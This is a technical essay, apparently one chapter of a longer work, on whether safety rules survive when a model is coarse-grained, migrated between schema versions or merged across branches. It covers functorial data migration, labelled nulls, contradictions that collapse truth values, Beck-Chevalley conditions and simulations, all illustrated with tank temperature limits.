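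Intervals are a simple example. Suppose the liquid in the tank also crystallises when its mean temperature is between 30 and 35 °C, so the safe means are below 30 or above 35 and up to 75. There is a smallest interval that contains all the safe means, but no largest interval inside them. An engineer who wants a single interval containing only safe means has to give up one of the two safe ranges.

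Ascari and colleagues show that the problem is worse when analysts use under-approximation to find bugs. In principle, taking complements turns any over-approximating domain into an under-approximating one. But the complement of an interval is never a single number, so the analysis loses track of a variable as soon as a program sets it to 0. They prove that, under certain conditions, no reasonably small under-approximating domain gives useful results for programs that repeatedly add to a variable. This difficulty arises when under-approximating what a program does, so it doesn't rule out under-approximating a safe set. Complements work well for that purpose, and Ascari and colleagues mention earlier research that used them to infer conditions that guarantee a program is correct. In the tank example, the sound rule is the complement of the interval of unsafe means, which lies above 40.

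Category theory adds nothing to these calculations for a single rule and a single merge. Katsumata, Rival and Dubut (2023), in *A Categorical Framework for Program Semantics and Semantic Abstraction*, point out that researchers usually work with ordered sets rather than general categories, because ordered sets are enough for many applications. The connection with the migration functors dates back at least to Abramsky (1990), who related abstract interpretation to Kan extensions, the general construction of which Sigma and Pi are examples, in *Abstract Interpretation, Logical Relations and Kan Extensions*.

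Categories become useful when the properties concern different variables. In an order, we can say that "z is at most 40" is stronger than "z is at most 80", but we cannot directly compare a statement about z with one about x and y. Kincaid and Zhu replace the order with a category in which an arrow from property P to property Q along a transformation f means that f sends every state with property P to one with property Q. If f takes the mean of x and y, there is an arrow from "both are at most 80" to "z is at most 80". This arrow is true of the tank but gives the wrong safety rule. The right rule comes from the arrow from "x or y is above 80" to "z is above 40", which justifies forbidding every mean above 40. Kincaid and Zhu also design analyses that preserve such arrows, so that a linear relation between two programs, such as taking a mean, carries over to what the analysis finds about them.

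Another advantage of the functorial account of databases is that the same mapping moves the data and translates proposed rules back for checking. But the account has no counterpart to Miné's algorithms for finding invariants or to automatic refinement, and it does not help in choosing what to merge. The British research agency ARIA has sought to combine the two traditions in its programme on guaranteed-safe AI. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists languages that can state and verify that one world model is a coarse-graining or sound abstraction of another, and includes certified abstract interpretation among the kinds of proof they might check.

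## What goes wrong when merged records have missing or conflicting values?

Merging records from different sources can leave a value missing or supply two values where the model allows only one. These problems arise with Sigma. *Algebraic Databases* shows that Delta and Pi leave the set of available numbers, strings and truth values unchanged, whereas Sigma can add unknown values or make distinct values equal.

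### Missing values

With a Match row linking the two entries for tank A, Sigma merged the core and wall logs into records for three tanks. Nobody had measured the wall of B or the core of C, so the cells for those measurements contain labelled nulls.

| Tank | coreTemp | wallTemp | Is the core above 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 | false |
| B | 84 | `B.wallTemp` | true |
| C | `C.coreTemp` | 60 | `C.coreTemp > 80` |

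The last cell for C is itself a truth value. Schultz and Wisnesky point out that an instance can contain truth values other than true and false. The laws of logic still apply to them. The type side in *Algebraic Databases* includes the law α ∨ ¬α = true, so one can prove that C's core is either above 80 or not above 80, but cannot prove which.

A program that checks for violations by searching for tanks with `(t.coreTemp > 80) = true` finds only B. If B were not in the data, it would find nothing, even though C's core could be at 95 °C. *Algebraic Databases* gives an example of a similar omission. An employee called Hypatia has an unknown salary x. Under the schema's equations, nobody earns more than their manager, and Hypatia manages someone who earns 150, so it can be proved that 150 ≤ x. One secretary earns 300, but a query for administrators who earn no more than a department's secretary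 leaves Hypatia out because it cannot be proved that x ≤ 300. If Hypatia earns 200, the result is incomplete.

Equations in the schema can settle some unknown values, as they settled the lower bound on x. Suppose the engineers have proved that a core is never more than 20 degrees hotter than its wall, and write this into the target schema. C's wall is at 60 °C, so its core is provably at most 80 °C and C passes. This result is reliable only if the equation is true. If the engineers write the safety rule itself into the schema, as `(t.coreTemp > 80) = false`, C also passes, but only because they have assumed what they wanted to check.

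### Certain answers

Database theorists study this problem as data exchange. *Data Exchange* (Fagin, Kolaitis, Miller and Popa, 2005) sets out the theory. It starts with source data and constraints that relate the data to a target schema, and calls any target database that meets the constraints a solution. There are usually many solutions, since C's core could have any temperature. A universal solution has a homomorphism to every other solution. This map leaves known values unchanged and may replace a labelled null with a known value or another null.

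There was exactly one map of this kind from Sigma's result to the inspectors' survey. Schultz and Wisnesky note that the chase guarantees only that at least one map exists from its result to each other solution.

A certain answer to a query is one that appears in every solution. It is impossible to check infinitely many solutions, but for positive queries, which combine patterns using only "and", "or" and "there exists", it is enough to run the query on a universal solution and discard any answer that contains a null. The remaining answers are certain because homomorphisms carry every match in the universal solution to the other solutions. No certain answer is missed because the universal solution is itself a solution.

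The argument fails for negated queries because a homomorphism preserves the facts in the data but need not preserve the absence of a fact. For the query "which tanks have a wall temperature other than 78?", a naive search returns B because the null `B.wallTemp` is a different symbol from 78, even though B's wall may turn out to be at 78 °C. Fagin and colleagues also allow a solution to contain extra rows, so unless the target's constraints forbid it, some solution contains another tank whose core is at 95 °C. The statement "no core is above 80" is then never certain, however complete the logs are.

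For a safety check, it makes more sense to consider only completions, the databases you get by replacing the nulls with numbers without adding rows. Even then, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that a tank is safe, so a tool has to search separately for tanks that provably break the rule and tanks that provably obey it.

| Tank | Provably above 80? | Provably not above 80? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
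| A | no | yes | safe |
| B | yes | no | unsafe |
| C | no | no | undetermined |

The rule is certain to hold only if every tank is provably not above 80. Software can check this as well as search for violations, but engineers have to ask for the check. A SQL CHECK constraint rejects a row only when its condition is false, so a missing reading passes. *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (Daimler and Wisnesky, 2019) presents functorial queries as free of SQL's problems with nulls. Labelled nulls do behave better in one respect, since `C.coreTemp` always equals itself, while in SQL, comparing a null with itself gives unknown. But a functorial query still returns only the rows that provably match, so a search for violations misses C.

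Running both searches can still miss a violation that is certain. Suppose the plant forbids overflow from a tank whose core is above 80 °C into one whose core is at or below 80 °C.

| Tank | coreTemp | overflow |
|---|---|---|
| B | 84 | C |
| C | `C.coreTemp` | A |
| A | 70 | A |

If C's core is above 80, C breaks the rule by overflowing into A. Otherwise, B breaks it by overflowing into C. Every completion therefore contains a violation, but no single tank provably violates the rule, so a row-by-row check leaves both B and C undetermined.

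A tool can catch this by computing a truth value for each tank and joining them with "or". Let p stand for `C.coreTemp > 80`. The violation has truth value ¬p at B, p at C and false at A. By the law above, ¬p ∨ p ∨ false = true, so the plant is certainly breaking the rule. The tool must compute the "or" in a separate step, because an "or" over all the rows is an aggregate, which the migration functors cannot compute.

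### Conflicting values

Now suppose that two teams measure the core of tank A at the same moment and get different results.

| Entry | Team | name | coreTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | first | A | 79 |
| q1 | second | A | 83 |

The target schema has a single Tank table with a key constraint: two tanks with the same name are the same tank. This makes p1 and q1 the same row. (In Schultz and Wisnesky's purely equational system, a Match row that points to both entries has the same effect.) A row has only one core temperature, and the contradiction then spreads in four steps:

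1. The two readings must be equal, so 79 = 83.
2. Subtracting 79 from both sides gives 0 = 4.
3. The axioms for order prove that `(1 ≤ 4) = true`. Replacing 4 with 0 gives `(1 ≤ 0) = true`.
4. The type side in *Algebraic Databases* has the axiom `(1 ≤ 0) = false`. Therefore true = false.

Once true equals false, any truth value α equals α ∧ true, and therefore α ∧ false, which is false. Every comparison is then both true and false. For example, we can prove that tank B, at 84 °C, is both within the 80 °C limit and above it. The same is true of every other tank in the plant, because all the tables share one type side. A verifier that accepts any proof of safety would approve the whole plant because of conflicting values for one sensor.

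Which numbers become equal depends on how much the teams disagree. Here, two whole numbers become equal exactly when they differ by a multiple of 4, so 80 equals 84 but not 81. If the teams had differed by one degree, all whole numbers would become equal.

Daimler and Wisnesky argue that functorial migrations always preserve integrity constraints, so queries "cannot go wrong". The collapsed data is consistent with this claim because it satisfies every equation in the target schema. But it also satisfies every other equation between truth values, including true = false, so the guarantee is useless for a safety rule.

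### Detecting a contradiction

Schultz and Wisnesky call an instance inconsistent if it proves that two distinct constants are equal, such as 1 = 2. More generally, an instance is a conservative extension of its schema if it proves no equations between the schema's own expressions beyond those the schema already proves. Their formalism does not require instances to be conservative. For example, their staff schema doesn't prove that the names Al and Carl are equal, but some of its instances do. They warn that only consistent instances can be meaningfully translated into an ordinary relational database. Delta and Pi preserve conservativity but Sigma does not, and Schultz and Wisnesky advise using Sigma with care.

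One can check the mapping for the danger before any data arrives. *Algebraic Databases* proves that Sigma leaves the type side unchanged for every instance exactly when, for each source table s, the values computable in S from a row of s correspond one-to-one to the values computable in T from a row of F(s). The Match table fails this test because two core temperatures are computable in S from a Match row, one through each foreign key, and F sends both to the same column.

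If Tank has only the columns `name` and `coreTemp`, the engineers can meet the condition by adding equations to S that require linked entries to have the same name and temperature. The readings of 79 and 83 then make the source data inconsistent, so somebody has to resolve the conflict before the migration. But the test also rejects mappings that only add nulls, such as the one from the core and wall logs, even when no values conflict.

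AQL, an earlier version of CQL, could also check the data itself. As Schultz and Wisnesky describe it, the program looks for an equation that gives the value of a symbol introduced by the instance, such as `p1.coreTemp = 79`, and substitutes that value everywhere else, repeating until no such equations remain. An instance passes if every remaining equation is trivial or already provable in the schema. For tank A, the procedure reduces `p1.coreTemp = q1.coreTemp` to 79 = 83, which is neither, so the instance does not pass.

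An instance that passes the check is certainly conservative, but one that fails may be harmless. Schultz and Wisnesky give the example of two unknown numbers, `infinity` and `undef`, with the single equation `infinity + 1 = undef + 1`. This equation doesn't make any distinct known values equal, but the check rejects it because neither side is a single unknown. For safety, this is the right way to err, since the check may raise false alarms but never approves a contradiction.

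No program can replace this check and always give the right answer, because inconsistency is only semi-decidable, like the validity of a schema mapping. A program can list the consequences of the equations one by one and stop if it reaches true = false, but if the data is consistent, it never gets there, and there is no general method for deciding when to give up. Schultz and Wisnesky add that conservativity is also undecidable for embedded dependencies, although it is decidable for the description logic behind OWL, a language for web ontologies.

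For Tank A, comparing the two readings is enough, without any of this machinery, because both are plain numbers. The chase makes the same kind of comparison in ordinary data exchange. It fails when a constraint would force two different constants to be equal, so the user learns of the conflict instead of receiving a collapsed database.

Engineers can also design the schema to prevent the conflict. Schultz and Wisnesky merge two sets of medical records in which the same patient is "Peter" in one and "Pete" in the other. They keep a separate name column for each source because a shared column would force the two strings to be equal. They recommend sharing a column only if its values will agree between sources. Social security numbers qualify, but job titles don't, since one database may have "CEO" where the other has "Chief Executive Officer".

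For the tank, this advice gives one row with two readings:

| Tank | firstTemp | secondTemp |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 83 |

Nothing collapses, but the old variable has been split, so the engineers must again choose an expression to replace it. The first team's reading is within the 80 °C limit, but the mean and the maximum break it.

### Flagged rows

Engineers may also want to migrate a list of the rows they have found to be unsafe. They can represent the list as a sub-instance U of the data I, which is a selection of rows from each table that includes every row a selected row points to. The inclusion map from U to I never sends two different rows to the same row. Delta and Pi preserve such maps because they are right adjoints, so the migrated U is still a sub-instance of the migrated I.

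Sigma does not always preserve them. Suppose S has the tables Core, Wall and Match, ignoring the temperatures for now. The data contains a core sensor b, a wall sensor c and a row a of Match that links them. Both sensors have reported dangerous temperatures, so U contains b and c. It leaves out a, which is only a link and which no flagged row points to.

| | Flagged part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | b, c | a, b, c |
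| After Sigma | b, c | one tank, with b = c |

Sigma merges the two ends of every link, a colimit known as a pushout, in both the whole instance I and its flagged part U. Tanks b and c become one tank in Σ(I) because I links them, but they remain two in Σ(U) because U lacks that link. The migrated inclusion, Σ(U) → Σ(I), therefore sends two flagged tanks to one tank, and Σ(U) is no longer a sub-instance of Σ(I).

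The mismatch can be larger. Schultz and Wisnesky observe that adding links makes a pushout smaller. In their example, two lists of two people, with all four possible links between them, merge into a single person. A flagged part that contained all four entries but none of the links would have four flagged rows for that one person. If a plant shuts down when two tanks are unsafe, this double counting could shut it down when only one is. The flagged copies also lose information. The wall temperature is unknown in b's copy, even though c has a measurement.

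The repair is to take the image, meaning the rows of Σ(I) that at least one row of Σ(U) maps to. In the example, this is the one tank, flagged once. The image is always a sub-instance because maps between instances respect the columns. If a flagged row u maps to r, then the row that u points to in any column maps to the row that r points to in that column.

By the adjunction, the image lies inside a sub-instance V of Σ(I) exactly when the unit η: I → Δ(Σ(I)) sends every row of U into Δ(V). The image is therefore the smallest sub-instance that contains the destination of every flagged row. It plays the same role for rows as the existential image does for states, so it is suitable for carrying unsafe rows but not safe ones. For example, if only b were flagged, the merged tank would be in the images of both the flagged part and the unflagged sensor c, and it should count as unsafe.

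A tool can detect and repair this failure whenever it can compute a finite result for Sigma. Since Sigma acts on maps as well as on data, the tool can compute where each flagged row goes and remove the duplicates.

Storing the flags in a separate table, with a foreign key to the sensor concerned, works better than using a true-or-false column called `unsafe`. Sigma then keeps every flag and points it to the merged tank, and a tank is unsafe if at least one flag points to it. With the column, if b were flagged and c were not, merging them would equate true with false and break every rule in the plant.

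## Does the result depend on the route through several versions?

Engineers may revise a model dozens of times and need to carry a safety rule from version 1 to version 30. They can carry it through every version in between or, if they have a mapping between the first and the last, in one step. Both routes give the same rule as long as every step uses the same functor or the same kind of image. The results can differ if the step-by-step route merges variables and later splits them again, or if it mixes Sigma with Pi.

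### In steps or all at once

Let F be a mapping from S to T, G a mapping from T to U, and H = G ∘ F the direct mapping from S to U. Writing the name of the mapping after each functor, the composition laws are

- ΔH = ΔF ∘ ΔG;
- ΣH ≅ ΣG ∘ ΣF;
- ΠH ≅ ΠG ∘ ΠF.

Delta composes exactly because it is defined by composition, and (J ∘ G) ∘ F and J ∘ (G ∘ F) are the same functor. Sigma composes up to isomorphism because it is left adjoint to Delta. Maps from ΣG(ΣF(I)) to J correspond to maps from ΣF(I) to ΔG(J), and these correspond to maps from I to ΔF(ΔG(J)), which is ΔH(J). So ΣG ∘ ΣF and ΣH are both left adjoints of ΔH, and left adjoints are unique up to isomorphism. The argument for Pi is the same with the arrows reversed. The two routes may label rows differently, but a rule about tanks and temperatures doesn't refer to the labels, so it has the same truth value in both results.

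For functions f: X → Y and g: Y → Z between state spaces, with h = g ∘ f, all three laws are equations:

- h⁻¹(C) = f⁻¹(g⁻¹(C));
- ∃h(A) = ∃g(∃f(A));
- ∀h(A) = ∀g(∀f(A)).

Suppose version 1 of a tank model has four sensors, each reading between 0 and 100 °C, and none may exceed 80 °C. Version 2 keeps the mean of the two core sensors and the mean of the two wall sensors, and version 3 keeps only the mean of those two means. The universal image limits each mean in version 2 to 40 °C, and then the single mean in version 3 to 20 °C. Going directly from version 1 to version 3 also gives a limit of 20 °C, because one sensor could read four times the overall mean while the others read 0 °C.

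The laws assume that the direct map is the composite of the steps. If three of the sensors are in the core and one is in the wall, the mean of the two means is no longer the mean of all four readings. The sound limit is then about 13.3 °C for the mean of the two means and 20 °C for the mean of all four readings, so an engineer who confuses them could apply a limit that is too high.

Migrating software through an intermediate version can give a different result from migrating it directly, even if each conversion is reversible. *Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* (Nakahata, 2026) makes this point in studying when the two routes agree. For example, suppose version 2 renames `coreTemp` and `wallTemp` to `t1` and `t2`, and the conversion to version 3 mistakenly treats `t1` as the wall temperature. Both conversions are reversible, but the route through version 2 turns a limit on the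 core temperature into a limit on the wall temperature.

### Merging and splitting back

Suppose version 2 merges some variables along a function f, and version 3 restores them. The engineers carry a safe set A forward with one of the two images, and then back with the preimage. The result depends on the image:

f⁻¹(∀f(A)) ⊆ A ⊆ f⁻¹(∃f(A)).

The first inclusion makes the universal image sound, and it follows from the adjunction with the preimage. The second holds because the fibre of f(s) contains s for any state s in A, so f(s) is in ∃f(A). Carrying the safe set forward by the universal image and pulling it back therefore never adds states, and doing the same with the existential image never removes any. For example, if f takes the mean of a core temperature x and a wall temperature y, "both at most 80" comes back as x + y ≤ 80 under the universal image and as x + y ≤ 160 under the existential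 image.

Repeating the same round trip has no further effect. After one trip with the universal image, the safe set is the union of the fibres contained in A. Each fibre is then entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so the next merge is exact. The existential image also leaves a union of whole fibres, in this case those that contained at least one safe state.

A different merge has different fibres, so it can cause a new loss. Suppose x and y are still temperatures between 0 and 100 °C, and later versions alternate between keeping their mean and keeping their maximum, restoring both variables after each merge.

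| Merges so far | Safe set with the universal image | Safe set with the existential image |
|---|---|---|
| none | both at most 80 | both at most 80 |
| mean | x + y ≤ 80 | x + y ≤ 160 |
| mean, maximum | both at most 40 | every state |
| mean, maximum, mean | x + y ≤ 40 | every state |
| mean, maximum, mean, maximum | both at most 20 | every state |

With the universal image, each further pair of merges halves the limit, until the plant can hardly operate. The rule disappears after two merges with the existential image, so a tank with both temperatures at 100 °C passes.

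The maximum would have preserved the original rule exactly. It causes a loss here only because the mean has already distorted the rule. Engineers can avoid this by storing each rule with the version they wrote it for and carrying it from there by the most direct map available. If `coreTemp` and `wallTemp` in the latest version are the same quantities as in the first, that map is the identity, and the limit is still 80.

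Splitting first and merging afterwards leaves a coarse rule B unchanged if every coarse state has at least one detailed state. The preimage of B is a union of whole fibres, so both of its images equal B.

### Restricting a rule to one site

Suppose one team is responsible only for the tanks at the north site. It can restrict the plant's detailed rule to the north tanks and then carry the result to the coarse model, or it can wait until the plant's rule has been carried to the coarse model and then restrict it. The Beck-Chevalley condition holds when both orders give the same result.

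Four sets are involved. X contains the detailed states of every tank (which tank it is, and its core and wall temperatures), and Z contains the coarse states (which tank it is, and the mean). W and Y are the parts of X and Z that concern north tanks. The functions f: X → Z and v: W → Y take the mean, while u: W → X and g: Y → Z are inclusions. These functions form a commutative square, meaning that f ∘ u = g ∘ v. The condition is

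g⁻¹(∀f(A)) = ∀v(u⁻¹(A)) and g⁻¹(∃f(A)) = ∃v(u⁻¹(A)).

The two routes agree whenever the square is a pullback, meaning W has exactly one element for each pair of states p in X and q in Y with f(p) = g(q). The fibre of q under v then matches the fibre of g(q) under f, so both routes use the same detailed states. If the limit is 80 °C for north tanks and 60 °C for south tanks, the universal image gives limits of 40 °C and 30 °C on the mean, and the north team gets 40 °C in either order.

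In logic, the condition means that substituting a value for one variable commutes with quantifying over another. nLab's *Beck-Chevalley condition*, an entry in an online wiki on category theory, describes this as "self-evident" for written formulas. Abbadini and Guffanti (2026), in *On the Beck-Chevalley condition*, note that for subsets it holds on every pullback square, and that half of it holds on any commutative square:

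∃v(u⁻¹(A)) ⊆ g⁻¹(∃f(A)).

Taking complements gives the inclusion that matters for safe sets, g⁻¹(∀f(A)) ⊆ ∀v(u⁻¹(A)). If the two routes disagree, restricting first gives the more permissive rule.

This can happen if the north team's detailed model leaves out some states. Suppose the team assumes that stirrers keep the core and the wall at the same temperature, so its W contains only states where the two are equal. The square still commutes, but it is no longer a pullback, because W has no element for a north tank at (100, 60). Carrying first, then restricting, still gives a limit of 40 on the mean. Restricting first gives 80, because a mean of 80 now implies that both temperatures are 80. If the stirrers never fail, 80 is correct and 40 is needlessly strict. If a stirrer can fail, the limit of 80 admits the tank at (100, 60).

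Whether two routes agree also depends on the language the rules are written in. Abbadini and Guffanti construct a logic that has the usual quantifiers and equality, but in which the condition fails on some pullback squares. The only predicates it allows on a non-empty set are "every element" and "no element". Let X contain the north tanks, Y the south tanks and Z both. The pullback is empty because no tank is in both X and Y. Carrying "every element" from X to Z gives "every element", since this language has nothing between all and none, and restricting that to Y gives every south tank. Restricting to the empty pullback first leaves nothing to carry, so the result on Y is "no element". Rounding rules to a convenient form, such as an interval, can cause similar disagreements between routes.

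For schemas, even a pullback with an unrestricted language is not enough to make the two routes agree. Suppose S has only the table Alarm, and T also has the table Tank, with the column `guards` from Alarm to Tank. If S has three alarms, Sigma creates a tank for each, so restricting the result to the Tank table gives three tanks. If we restrict first, the pullback is empty because S has no Tank table, so Sigma produces no tanks. The rule "there are at most two tanks" therefore fails on the first route and holds on the second.

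Spivak and Wisnesky prove that the routes agree if one replaces the pullback with a comma category, which also records paths such as `guards`. The routes also agree on a pullback if every table of S has exactly the same columns as the table it maps to, which is the condition under which Sigma is a plain union. This example doesn't meet that condition because Alarm has no `guards` column in S.

### Versions with no mapping between them

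Two versions may each record something the other lacks. Suppose version S has a table Tank with columns `name`, `coreTemp` and `pressure`, and version T has a table Vessel with columns `name`, `coreTemp` and `flow`. A mapping from S to T would have to send `pressure` to something in T, and a constant would be formally valid but meaningless. The same problem arises with `flow` in the other direction.

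The engineers can instead write a third schema R for what the versions share, with a mapping P from R to S and a mapping Q from R to T. Category theorists call this arrangement a span. The Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) applies the same idea to changes in a file's type. For example, when a field is added, an old record is related to a new one whenever their shared fields are related.

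To check vessels against a rule on S, we copy their data back to R with ΔQ and then move it to S with either ΣP or ΠP. As before, ΣP leaves the missing pressure unknown, while ΠP makes one copy of each tank for every possible pressure. Suppose the rule on S is "no tank is both above 80 °C and above 5 bar", and T has one vessel at 84 °C and another at 60 °C.

| Columns in R | Functor from R to S | Vessel at 84 °C | Vessel at 60 °C |
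|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `coreTemp` | Sigma | undetermined | passes |
| `name`, `coreTemp` | Pi | fails | passes |
| `name` | Sigma | undetermined | undetermined |
| `name` | Pi | fails | fails |

The verdict therefore depends on both what the engineers included in R and which functor they chose. Pi is the safer choice for a ban, because it treats a missing value as the worst possible one, but it is unsafe for a requirement that something exist. If the plant must have at least one tank below 2 bar to receive an overflow, Pi satisfies the requirement with a copy that it created, whereas Sigma leaves it undetermined whether the requirement is met.

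Nobody has to build Pi's infinite table to use it. Combining the exact tests for Pi and Delta shows that, for a pattern constraint m on S and a T-instance J,

ΠP(ΔQ(J)) satisfies m exactly when J satisfies ΣQ(ΔP(m)).

With both shared columns in R, this test reduces to "no vessel is above 80 °C", whatever its pressure.

If every step in a longer chain of spans is a Delta followed by a Sigma, and all the value types are ordinary tables, the comma-category result lets one move all the Deltas to the front. The composition laws then combine the chain into a single span. The same works for chains of Delta and Pi.

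A chain that uses Sigma and later Pi is harder to simplify. Spivak and Wisnesky can reorder the two when Sigma is a plain union, but they give an example in which the same formula fails for a general Sigma. Restated with the original three tanks, where t1 overflows into t2, and t2 and t3 each overflow into themselves, the example maps the Tank table to a schema with one table and no columns. Sigma merges t1 with t2 and leaves two rows, one for each group of connected tanks, but the reordered version gives three rows, one for each tank. This is one reason their query language, FQL, restricts Sigma to plain unions.

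### Two branches edited in parallel

Suppose two teams edit copies of the same schema R at the same time. The first adds a table Valve, with a foreign key to Tank, and the rule "every tank has a valve". The second adds a column `pressure` and the rule "no tank is above 5 bar". R maps to both branches, so this is a span again, but the goal is now a schema that includes both sets of changes.

Schultz and Wisnesky join the two branches by taking the pushout of the two mappings. The pushout contains the tables and columns of both branches, merges the two copies of each table that came from R, and adds an equation that makes the two copies of each old column equal. If both branches map to another schema and those mappings agree on R, exactly one mapping from the pushout to that schema is compatible with them. In the example, the joined schema T has one Tank table with a `pressure` column, and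 the Valve table points to the Tank table.

Each branch has a mapping to T, so both rules can be translated to T. By the satisfaction condition, a T-instance J obeys both translated rules exactly when the data that Delta extracts for each branch obeys that branch's own rule. A T-instance is equivalent to a pair of instances, one for each branch, with the same data on R. So if each team's data set obeys its own rule and the two agree on everything that R records, they combine into one T-instance that obeys both translated rules.

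The data sets often differ because each team has also added rows. Schultz and Wisnesky then move both data sets to T with Sigma and merge the rows that the engineers have linked. Moving the links through either branch gives the same result, by the composition law for Sigma. But the rules may no longer hold. If the second team has added a tank t4, then t4 has no valve in T, and the first team's rule fails even though the data in each branch satisfied that branch's rule.

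A tool can check for this by using Delta to extract the first team's part of the joined data. If the result is isomorphic to the data the team started with, all its first-order rules still hold. If not, the rules need checking again.

Combining two edits can also produce unknown values. In an example from the Topos Institute, one person adds a row to a spreadsheet while another adds a column. Git, the standard version control program, compares text line by line and reports a conflict across the whole new row, although only the cell where the new row and column meet is unknown. Sigma puts a labelled null in that cell, so a rule about the new column is undetermined only for the new row.

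Other conflicts come from the schemas themselves. If both teams independently add a `wallTemp` column, the pushout has two of them, because R had no such column to link them. A limit of 80 °C from the first branch then covers only the first team's column, so a reading of 95 °C in the second team's column passes. LocalCharts' *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models*, a forum proposal, accepts such duplicates in one design, where two people who each add a species to the same model get two new species in the merged model. The proposal also mentions giving each entity a unique identifier. For the tanks, somebody would still have to decide that the two columns record the same quantity.

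Suppose instead that both teams replace `temp` with `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`, but one maps `temp` to their maximum and the other to their mean. If the engineers also identify the new columns, the pushout includes the equation

max(coreTemp, wallTemp) = mean(coreTemp, wallTemp),

which is true only when the two temperatures are equal. A tank at (70, 78) would make 78 equal to 74, and the contradiction would spread to every rule in the plant.

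Two rules can also be incompatible without any such equation. One branch may limit `temp` to 40 °C to slow a reaction, while the other requires at least 50 °C to keep the liquid from crystallising. Both rules translate correctly, but no tank can satisfy both, so they hold together only in a plant with no tanks.

Schultz and Wisnesky's pushouts always exist, so none of these conflicts stops the merge. LocalCharts suggests that a version control system for models may need extra objects to represent unresolved conflicts, as the program Pijul has for text. To check a joined schema, engineers can add a test tank whose values are all unknown, write both branches' limits as equations, and look for a proof that true equals false. This would expose the incompatible limits of 40 and 50 °C. It would miss the clash between the maximum and the mean, because the two are equal in a tank whose temperatures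 are all the same. Engineers therefore also need to test the schema with real readings.

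## Do statements about time and probability carry over?

Statements about time and probability carry over from one model to another only if the map between the models respects how their states change. The migration functors cannot ensure this, because they move snapshots, which describe a system at a single moment. "No tank is above 80 °C" is a rule about a snapshot, but a safety specification is more likely to require that no tank ever goes above 80 °C, or that the probability of a tank doing so within a year is below some limit.

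Some statements about time carry over if the schema includes a log with a time column. For example, "No reading in the log is above 80" is an ordinary denial constraint, and the satisfaction condition translates it exactly along Delta. But this constraint covers only recorded readings, whereas a certificate has to cover every future course the system could take, so the model must describe how each state leads to the next.

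### Merges that respect the dynamics

Suppose each state has exactly one successor. Let u give the next detailed state and u′ the next coarse state, and let f be the coarse-graining map. Then f commutes with the dynamics if, for every detailed state x,

f(u(x)) = u′(f(x)).

Taking a step and then merging gives the same coarse state as merging and then taking a step. Applying this at each step shows that f turns every run of the detailed model into a run of the coarse one.

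For Fong and Spivak's table of machine states, the equation is the earlier requirement that a map between instances respect the column `next`. The tank schemas have no such column. A mapping between them determines a coarse-graining map from `coreTemp` and `wallTemp` alone, so a formally valid mapping can produce a merge that violates the equation.

The mean of a tank's two temperatures is an example. Suppose the tank stands in air at 20 °C. In each step its core and wall exchange some heat, which leaves their mean unchanged, and its wall loses a fifth of its excess over the air temperature. With the core at 100 °C and the wall at 60 °C, the wall loses 8 degrees, so the mean falls from 80 to 76. With the two temperatures swapped, the wall loses 16 degrees and the mean falls to 72. A mean of 80 therefore has no single successor, and no function u′ satisfies the equation. (The age-group model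 has the same trouble: adults there do not infect children, so the total number of infections need not follow the old equations.)

Engineers can still use the mean if they let a coarse state have several successors. If both temperatures are between 0 and 100 °C, a mean of 80 implies a wall between 60 and 100 °C, so the next mean is somewhere from 72 to 76. A coarse model that allows all of these values includes whatever the real tank does. Writing x → x′ when x′ is a possible successor of x, computer scientists distinguish two conditions:

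- f is a simulation if x → x′ always implies f(x) → f(x′);
- f is a bisimulation if, in addition, whenever f(x) → y′ there is a step x → x′ with f(x′) = y′.

A simulation may add runs that no detailed state can follow. For instance, the coarse tank can go from 80 to 72, but a detailed tank at (100, 60) cannot make the corresponding move. A bisimulation adds no such runs. If every state in both models has exactly one successor, both conditions reduce to the equation above.

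### Which claims about time carry over

Suppose f is a simulation and every run of the coarse model stays in a set B of safe coarse states. Any detailed run maps to a coarse run, so it stays in the preimage of B. If B lies inside the universal image of the detailed safe set A, the detailed run also stays in A. Without a simulation, this condition on B would not guarantee safety, because a detailed run might have no corresponding coarse run.

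"Something good can be reached" does not carry over in this direction. Suppose the detailed model has three states: normal, hot with a working pump, and hot with a stuck pump. A hot tank with a working pump returns to normal in one step, and one with a stuck pump stays hot forever. If the coarse model merges the two hot states, it keeps the step from "hot" to "normal", so a hot tank can always recover in the coarse model, even though one with a stuck pump cannot recover in the detailed model.

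The coarse model can also err in the other direction. Suppose only the state with the stuck pump can lead to a burst, and the plant never enters that state. The tank never bursts in the detailed model, but the coarse model still allows it to go from "normal" to "hot" to "burst". Clarke and colleagues' tool removes this kind of false alarm by splitting a coarse state.

The table assumes that the conditions "bad" and "good" are each constant on every fibre, and that the coarse model's starting states are the images of the detailed model's.

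| Claim | Coarse to detailed, f a simulation | Detailed to coarse, f a simulation | f a bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run ever reaches a bad state | carries over | can fail | both directions |
| Every run eventually reaches a good state | carries over if detailed runs never get stuck | can fail | both directions |
| Some run reaches a good state | can fail | carries over | both directions |
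| Wherever a run has got to, it can still reach a good state | can fail | can fail | both directions |

The first two claims are about all runs. Model-checking researchers express such claims in a temporal logic called ACTL\*, and all of them carry over from the coarse model to the detailed one in the same way. The last row is the relevant one for a plant with an emergency shutdown. "The operators can always still shut down" combines a claim about all runs with a claim about some run, so a simulation is not enough to transfer it in either direction.

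The second row has a practical limitation because merging often creates loops. In the pump example, the stuck pump gives the coarse state "hot" a step back to itself, so the coarse model has a run that stays hot forever. The engineers therefore cannot use the coarse model to prove that a tank with a working pump always cools down, even though this is true.

The definition also requires a coarse step for every detailed step. If the detailed model advances by one second and the coarse one by a minute, a coarse proof that the mean never exceeds 40 covers only one second in every sixty, so the tank could overheat and recover in between.

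### Merging states that fail at different rates

Probabilities make merging harder, because a coarse model needs a single number for states that have different probabilities in the detailed model. Suppose a pump in good condition (state A) fails with probability 0.01 per step, a worn pump (state B) fails with probability 0.20, and a pump never changes from A to B or back. The next version of the model has a single state, "running". If the engineers treated A and B as rows of a table with a failure probability column, and merged them with Sigma, they would force 0.01 = 0.20 and collapse the type side.

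They might average the two and use 0.105. The probability of failure within two steps is then 1 − 0.895² ≈ 0.20. For a worn pump it is 1 − 0.80² = 0.36.

| Pump | Fails within 2 steps | Fails within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| stays in A | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| stays in B | 0.36 | 0.89 |
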